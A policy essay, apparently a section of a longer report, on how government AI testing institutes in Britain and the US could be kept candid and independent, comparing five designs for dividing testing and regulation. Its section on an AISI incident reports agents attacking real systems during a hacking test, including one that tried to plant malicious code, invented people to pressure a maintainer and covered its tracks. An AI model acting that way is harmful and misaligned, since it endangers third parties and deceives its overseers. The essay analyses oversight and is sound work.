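### Reasons to play down a danger or stress it

Ministers want people to use AI. In a statement to Parliament in September 2026, Narayan said that seizing the opportunity of AI "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology". A frightening test result improves understanding but damages confidence, so an institute whose ministers want both has a reason to describe such a result gently. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a needless scare could discourage patients from using a tool that would have helped them.

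But an institute also has to justify its budget, which is harder after a year without bad news. AISI's extra £120 million came in October, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems, though the timing doesn't prove that the incidents led to the money. Developers also have a motive to publicise danger, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' tools. This seems unlikely for the incident at AISI, which embarrassed the institute and interrupted its riskiest hacking tests for about two months.

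These pressures don't necessarily cancel out. An institute could stress the dangers of AI in general, which helps its budget, while playing down the flaws of a particular company's model because it needs that company's permission to test it. Frequent warnings are therefore weak evidence that an institute is frank about everything.

### When "tested" sounds like "approved"

The US government also tests cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes them with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. People who hear that the government has tested a car can reasonably assume that a standard exists and that anyone can look up the result.

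Neither assumption holds for an AI model. Neither AISI nor CAISSI has a general pass mark, and CAISSI has published few results on American models since June. "Tested by CAISSI" means only that its staff had access to the model and ran some tests.

Both institutes have warned against overinterpreting their test results. In early 2024 AISI said that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". When the two institutes published their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year, they called the findings preliminary and said they had had limited time and resources.

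These warnings are accurate but can easily fail to reach the public. A developer can truthfully mention in a launch announcement that AISI tested its model, and few customers will look up what AISI thinks a test can establish. The problem is worse when the results are good. A test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, so it gives people better reason for alarm than for reassurance.

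People may also assume that a government tester can act on what it finds. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 UK residents in late 2024, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The survey is sound evidence of which powers people want, but it doesn't show whether they trust AISI, which can't stop a product from being used. Someone who thinks AISI can block a dangerous model will be more reassured by its tests than they should be.

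### Who controls the US centre

In October 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. Cairncross was among the officials who reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports in June.

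The Associated Press published its own account on 8 November. Two former government officials told the AP that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. CAISSI still had no permanent director who could object to the arrangement or defend it.

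Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or that somebody could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. Others replied that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

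That reply has some force. The centre's budget is tiny, and OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give it more money and support. AISI is also close to political leaders, since it belongs to the Cabinet Office and can write to the prime minister, and it still publishes unwelcome findings. But an informal arrangement is a poor way to get the benefits, because it doesn't come with a budget and makes it harder for Congress to learn who gave the centre an instruction.

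None of these accounts describes anyone altering a finding. But the centre publishes so little that outsiders would probably not notice if this happened.

Control of the centre became less clear on 4 October, when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. None of its four members runs the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

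Trump did not specify the force's powers, so it is unclear whether it will direct the tests, but he wants it to keep America in the lead. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) quotes Clayton telling the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." A group with this aim has an obvious use for threat assessments, but much less use for a public report that a leading American model is unsafe. The force will also meet consumers, religious groups and public-interest groups, which might reassure them if officials bring evidence.

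Five days before that announcement, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pact at the White House. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the results.

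*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the pact "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less reassuring, saying that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

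The pact relies on the companies' own staff, directors and auditors for checks that the public might expect a government institute to make. Good auditors could still find serious problems, and the pact leaves open whether its steps will become law. But by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Unless someone publishes the auditors' findings, the public has little to rely on beyond the companies' own assurances.

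### AISI's own incident

In August 2026, AISI had to report on its own conduct. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, the agents also acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a project maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases they had come close.

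AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. It had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Some instructions contained errors that led agents to treat the challenge as having no legitimate solution, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

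The institute admitted most of this plainly, including that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. But some of its wording favoured the institute. It called the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and the test a "controlled evaluation", which is hard to reconcile with the lack of live monitoring. These phrases make AI sound alarming and AISI sound safe, so both pressures on the institute may have influenced them.

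AISI also wrote, correctly, that the "overwhelming majority" of runs had gone as intended (112 of 122). But nine of the ten that didn't used Mythos 5, which took part in only 43 runs, so about one in five of its runs went wrong. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and this figure is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave elsewhere. Even so, reporting it would have given readers a very different impression.

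The minister's account was more reassuring in places. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, and that some of the agents' tasks had been impossible. Narayan left out AISI's finding that agents had also misbehaved when they could complete the task properly, but did warn of a significant risk to public safety if AI advances faster than the means of controlling it.

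Outside experts disagreed about how badly AISI had behaved. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC): "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and praised the disclosure, but agreed that AISI should have had monitoring built for the test. AISI declined the magazine's requests for an interview.

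AISI did most of the reviewing itself. In October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Both organisations know the evidence well, but Anthropic has an interest in blaming the test's design, and AISI has an interest in blaming the model. AISI planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but in August the two were still working out its scope.

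The institute also decided when it was safe to resume its riskiest hacking tests. It had paused them and promised to make three changes first: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and better test design. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. The NCSC, which is also part of the government, had helped with the work. AISI may well have been right to resume, but it had set the conditions itself and then judged that it had met them, which is close to what Sunak meant by companies marking their own homework.

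AISI's disclosure counts in its favour, but less than it would if the incident had been easy to hide. The attack took place in public on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and AISI needed the company's help to clean up. AISI also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Publishing any it finds would be much better evidence of candour, because outsiders would not otherwise have known about it.

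### BSE and the Food Standards Agency

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. In 1989 a group of scientists led by Richard Southwood judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials spent years telling people that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

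On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because the public felt betrayed in 1996 and stopped trusting official statements about risk. It also found that people had gone on citing Southwood's provisional opinion as though it were a scientific certainty. People could easily come to treat "Tested by AISI" the same way.

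The agriculture ministry had a conflict of interest because it both supported farmers and protected consumers, but Phillips found that it had not favoured farmers at consumers' expense. For AI, this is more worrying than a finding of favouritism would have been, because it means that honest officials with no wish to protect an industry can still mislead the public if they fear causing a scare.

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, before Phillips reported and after BSE and other food scares had damaged trust in the ministry. Parliament gave the agency the main objective of protecting public health and consumers' other interests in food. It also let the agency publish its advice, including advice to ministers, after weighing any need for confidentiality. Ministers can still reject the advice, but once it is published they can't easily pretend that the agency agreed with them.

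The agency soon had to discuss an uncertain risk of its own. Scientists thought BSE might have spread to sheep, though nobody had found it in a British flock. The agency told the public about this theoretical risk and said it was not advising people to stop eating lamb. People who wanted to be more cautious than the agency advised had the information to do so.

A similar power would suit an AI testing institute less well. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability might help someone commit a crime, which advice about lamb doesn't, so the institute would have to withhold more. AISI also has to borrow unreleased models from their developers, whereas the Food Standards Agency can buy meat in any shop. Developers might lend AISI fewer models if it had a right to publish whatever it found.

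## Ways to divide the roles

Even if the institute had a right to publish, the government would still have to decide who should do the testing and who should act on the results. It can leave all four roles with one institute and assign them to separate staff, or it can give some of the roles to a regulator, an intelligence agency, outside assessors or an international body.

### One institute with internal walls

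The cheapest change is to divide the institute internally. One team could test models alongside developers while another advised on the models' release. The teams would have separate managers, files and budgets, and neither could see the other's work without permission.

Britain's official statistics are organised this way. The UK Statistics Authority contains both the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces figures such as the inflation rate, and a regulator that decides whether those figures deserve an official mark of quality. The regulator's head reports to the Authority's board, not to the ONS. In 2013 the Authority removed the mark from the Retail Prices Index, one of the best-known ONS figures, so the separation can work even when a decision embarrasses the ONS. But the ONS and the regulator answer to the same board, and in 2019 a committee of MPs called for a clearer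 separation.

An AI institute could do this without a new law, and it would keep all its testers and secure computers together. But the director would still see both sides of the wall and answer to a minister. An engineer who mentions a weak safeguard to the testing team would have to trust the director not to pass the remark to the release team. Outsiders couldn't see the wall either, so it would do little to persuade a rival government.

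### A technical institute and a separate regulator

The Commons committee favours a version of this design, in which AISI tests models and an accountable government decides what risk is acceptable. The European Union has divided the roles in food safety in a similar way since 2002. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assess products such as pesticides and publish their opinions. The European Commission and national governments then decide what companies may sell. As with the Food Standards Agency, politicians can depart from the advice, but the advice is public.

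EFSA relies heavily on studies that companies supply. A company could once run several studies and submit only the favorable ones. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of a study when they commission it, and an unexplained omission can delay an application. A similar rule for AI would require developers to register their dangerous-capability tests before running them. That would make it harder to withhold a bad result, as Boeing did with a simulator test.

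This design costs more than internal walls, and developers will stay candid with the tester only if the law limits what it passes to the regulator. It also doesn't guarantee independence from industry. In 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board left to run the European branch of a research institute that food companies fund.

### A security agency with a public arm

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been part of the intelligence agency GCHQ since it opened in 2016. It can use secret intelligence about attacks to write public advice for businesses and households. An AI testing body inside an intelligence agency would have the same advantage, along with staff who already hold security clearances.

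The NCSC has also overseen tests of a company's products. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British clearances examined its telecoms equipment. A board led by a senior GCHQ official, and later by the head of the NCSC, supervised the work and published yearly reports. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment, and in 2019 it described serious defects in Huawei's software engineering. An intelligence agency can therefore publish critical findings about a company that gives it access. But many British politicians already distrusted Huawei, a foreign supplier, and an agency might find it harder to embarrass a company that ministers were trying to attract.

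The United States has given its intelligence agency the larger role without creating much of a public arm. The NSA has a key part in the voluntary testing programme, and a top official said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Senator Warner's bill from July would go further. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market, while NIST would host a new risk board (summarised in PolicyRisk, 2026, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). The bill would also create a public registry of models. It defines a frontier model by how well it could perform dangerous tasks, so a small but dangerous model would count too (U.S. Senate, 2026).

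If the NSA had a model's weights, it could test the model far more thoroughly than a tester who can only send prompts. But an agency whose work includes breaking into computers may also want to use the abilities it finds. GCHQ has the same conflict over software flaws. In 2018 it published its process for handling them, which starts from a presumption in favour of telling the maker. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that considers disputed cases, which is a sensible safeguard, but that person also works for GCHQ. And a foreign government has even less reason to believe a spy agency than a standards body.

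### Outside assessors

Under this design, officials still make the decisions, but people outside the government check the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 because the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

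The criticism overstates the NSA's control. According to IAPS, a US think tank, the order requires consultation on the process and threshold with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST. But they all work for the same administration, so the critics are right in their main complaint that nobody outside it checks the work.

The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't need developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

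These assessors would be independent of developers but much less independent of the NSA, the agency they were checking. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and the NSA itself sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposed a new research centre to serve the Commerce Department, and a centre like that could more easily contradict the NSA. In either case, the assessor would need permission to say publicly that it disagreed, even if it had to keep its reasons secret.

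Two American bills would rely on private evaluators. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation. The Commerce Department would license these evaluators after checking that they were independent of the AI industry. The evaluators could demand records, systems and interviews with staff. At least every six months, an evaluator would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. An evaluator that cleared an unsafe model would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Only the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt to a model, normally for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods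 of 90 days.

Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But they would need no licence and could certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

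To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order could harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. In the terms of the threshold rule described earlier, the court would have to count the harm from a false alarm but wouldn't have to count the harm from a miss.

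Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress in June to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. The October draft keeps a version of that power but makes it much harder to use. Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department's unexplained order in June led the company to shut down two models. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

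Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Strong evidence for this worry comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013. They assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was about 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

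A model's abilities are harder to measure than factory emissions, so AI evaluators may have more room to please a client. Licensing would help, but the FRONTIER Act would still let developers choose their evaluators. If each of ten licensed evaluators had an independent 10% chance of being willing to clear a particular unsafe company, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the company would have a strong incentive to find that evaluator. Assigning evaluators at random would reduce the chance to 10%. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders in September to make audits mandatory and independent. The Gujarat experiment suggests that independence depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor.

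### An international body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a more useful precedent for testing AI models than the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors are the usual example for verifying an AI treaty. The OPCW relies on national laboratories that have to keep passing its proficiency tests, and it sends samples from suspected attacks to at least two of them. In 2018 British government scientists identified the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed their finding. The OPCW published a summary and gave member governments the full report. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, still denied responsibility.

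An international AI body could give the same model to institutes in two countries, mixed in with decoy models whose abilities the body already knew. If an American institute scored the decoys correctly, Chinese officials would have trouble dismissing its other results as political. The body could do this with few testers of its own.

But it would be slow to set up, and governments would hesitate to show it their best tests or their companies' unreleased models. The right to inspect might also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. That rule is much stronger than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which requires a consensus before such a visit can begin. Yet no member of the convention has ever demanded one of these inspections, perhaps because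 accusing another government is diplomatically risky even when the rules make it easy.

### The five designs compared

The ratings in this table are judgements. They assume that each body has competent staff and that the only protective rules are those mentioned in the table.

| Test | One institute with walls | Institute and regulator | Security agency with a public arm | Outside assessors | International body |
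|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary, as now | Good if the regulator can order it | Very good if the law compels it | Good if the law compels it | Only what the treaty allows |
| Candour from developers | Poor if another team can block a release | Good if the law limits what testers pass on | Mixed, since the agency may want to use what it learns | Good, unless reports trigger penalties | Poor |
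| Independence from developers | Fair | Good | Good | Good for research centres; poor for evaluators that developers choose | Good |
| Independence from ministers | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair for research centres; good for private evaluators | Good, though powerful members can apply pressure |
| Secrecy where needed | Good | Fair | Very good | Very good for research centres; fair for private evaluators | Poor between rivals |
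| Publication | Whatever ministers allow | Good | Good for advice; poor for test results | Poor for research centres; good for private evaluators with a duty to publish | Summaries only |
| Credibility abroad | Poor | Fair | Very poor | Fair | Very good |
| Use of scarce staff | Very good | Fair | Good | Fair, though it may attract new people | Poor, unless it uses national laboratories |

The security agency is the best at keeping secrets and the worst at persuading foreigners, and the international body is the reverse. This trade-off is hard to avoid, because persuading a rival requires showing it information it can check. The conflicts with developers and ministers are easier to reduce, since much depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the testers. A government can change these arrangements without creating a new body.

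### Rules that could protect the testers

An institute with a legal right to access models could publish unwelcome findings without fear of losing that access. But the penalty for refusing access would have to be large enough to deter companies. Warner's bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, and the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million a day for refusing an evaluator. A company that made $10 million a day from a new model could pay either amount and still profit, so the FRONTIER Act's other remedy, a court injunction, may matter more. Neither fines nor an injunction would make engineers volunteer what they know, and a British law would be hard to apply to a model that an American company hadn't yet released in Britain.

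A fixed term for the director would make it harder for ministers to remove somebody over an awkward finding, but it means little if the government can end the term early. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, and President Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into it. The head of the US Government Accountability Office is better protected, because only Congress can cut short the 15-year term. In June a House committee approved a bill to put the US centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another draft from that month would require the Commerce Department to appoint a director, ArcaMax reported.

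Congress might not be able to protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give that protection to the sole head of a powerful consumer-finance agency. A director who only measures models may be easier to protect than one who can halt them, which is another reason to give somebody else the power to halt them. Even a secure director would depend on ministers for the institute's budget.

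A duty to publish would stop an institute or its ministers from choosing which results the public sees. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this duty for developers, who would have to publish their evaluators' reports within 30 days. They could remove material only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, privacy, or public, national or computer security. They would have to describe and justify each removal, and the Commerce Department could read the full report to judge whether they had removed too much. These exceptions could cover most of a report on hacking, so the department's review is essential. Even with the exceptions, a duty to publish could reduce the access that developers voluntarily give an institute.

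The institute needs someone else to tell if ministers suppress a finding. American inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, report particularly serious problems to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but can't withhold it. An AI institute could have the same right, with secret findings going to a legislative committee that handles intelligence. Legislators might still do nothing, and testers might be afraid to use the right if they could be dismissed the way President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

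Recusal addresses self-review and loyalty to former employers. Testers would not judge a safeguard they had helped repair or assess a company they had recently left. American ethics rules already keep most federal officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year. Recusal is difficult in small teams. If four of an institute's six biology specialists had helped OpenAI, only two could assess the result, and they would be judging their colleagues' work. Recusal also does nothing about an institute's wish to keep a developer happy.

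Outside testers could give a second opinion, but developers worry about leaks and theft. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose a way to manage these risks. They define three levels of access. At the lowest, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. At the middle level, the tester also gets partial access to the model's internal components and can, for example, train it further on new data. At the highest level, the tester has access to the weights and training data.

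The framework then matches the kinds of access with seven security risks, such as theft of the model, tampering, or access that continues after the test has ended. Each risk has its own precautions, like a time limit on the tester's account to prevent lingering access. Developers and testers each know which precautions are their responsibility.

This would make it harder for a developer to refuse outside testing by citing security in general terms. But Hurel and colleagues deliberately don't define how much access is sufficient, which is what developers and testers are most likely to argue about. Google, which would have to grant some of this access, supported the project. The framework also covers private evaluators, not government regulators, so a public institute would have to adapt it.

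### Duplicated tests and scarce expertise

The main objection to splitting the roles is that two bodies would run the same tests with half the experts each. This is a serious problem for tests that need secret knowledge, such as those on biological weapons, because so few people can run them. It is also a problem when time is short, because an outside assessor would need some of the 30 days the executive order gives the US government with a model.

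But a government can separate the decisions without duplicating all the tests. A regulator can read the institute's logs, and a second team can repeat a random sample of its tests. If that team repeats 10% of the tests and can recognise a softened result, an institute that softened one result would have a 10% chance of being caught. The chance would rise to 41% for five softened results and 88% for 20. The second team could therefore be much smaller than the first and still discourage the institute from regularly softening results. However, it would probably miss a single false result about a very dangerous model, so it would be worth paying for a full repeat of the tests on models like that.

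Splitting the work may also increase the number of experts available. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a federally funded research centre can compete with industry for staff, which ordinary government offices struggle to do. Such a centre might attract people who would refuse a civil service salary. But if it hired mostly from the existing institute, the country would have about the same number of testers and more managers. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether there were enough evaluators and how independent they were, so Congress would learn whether the split had added experts.
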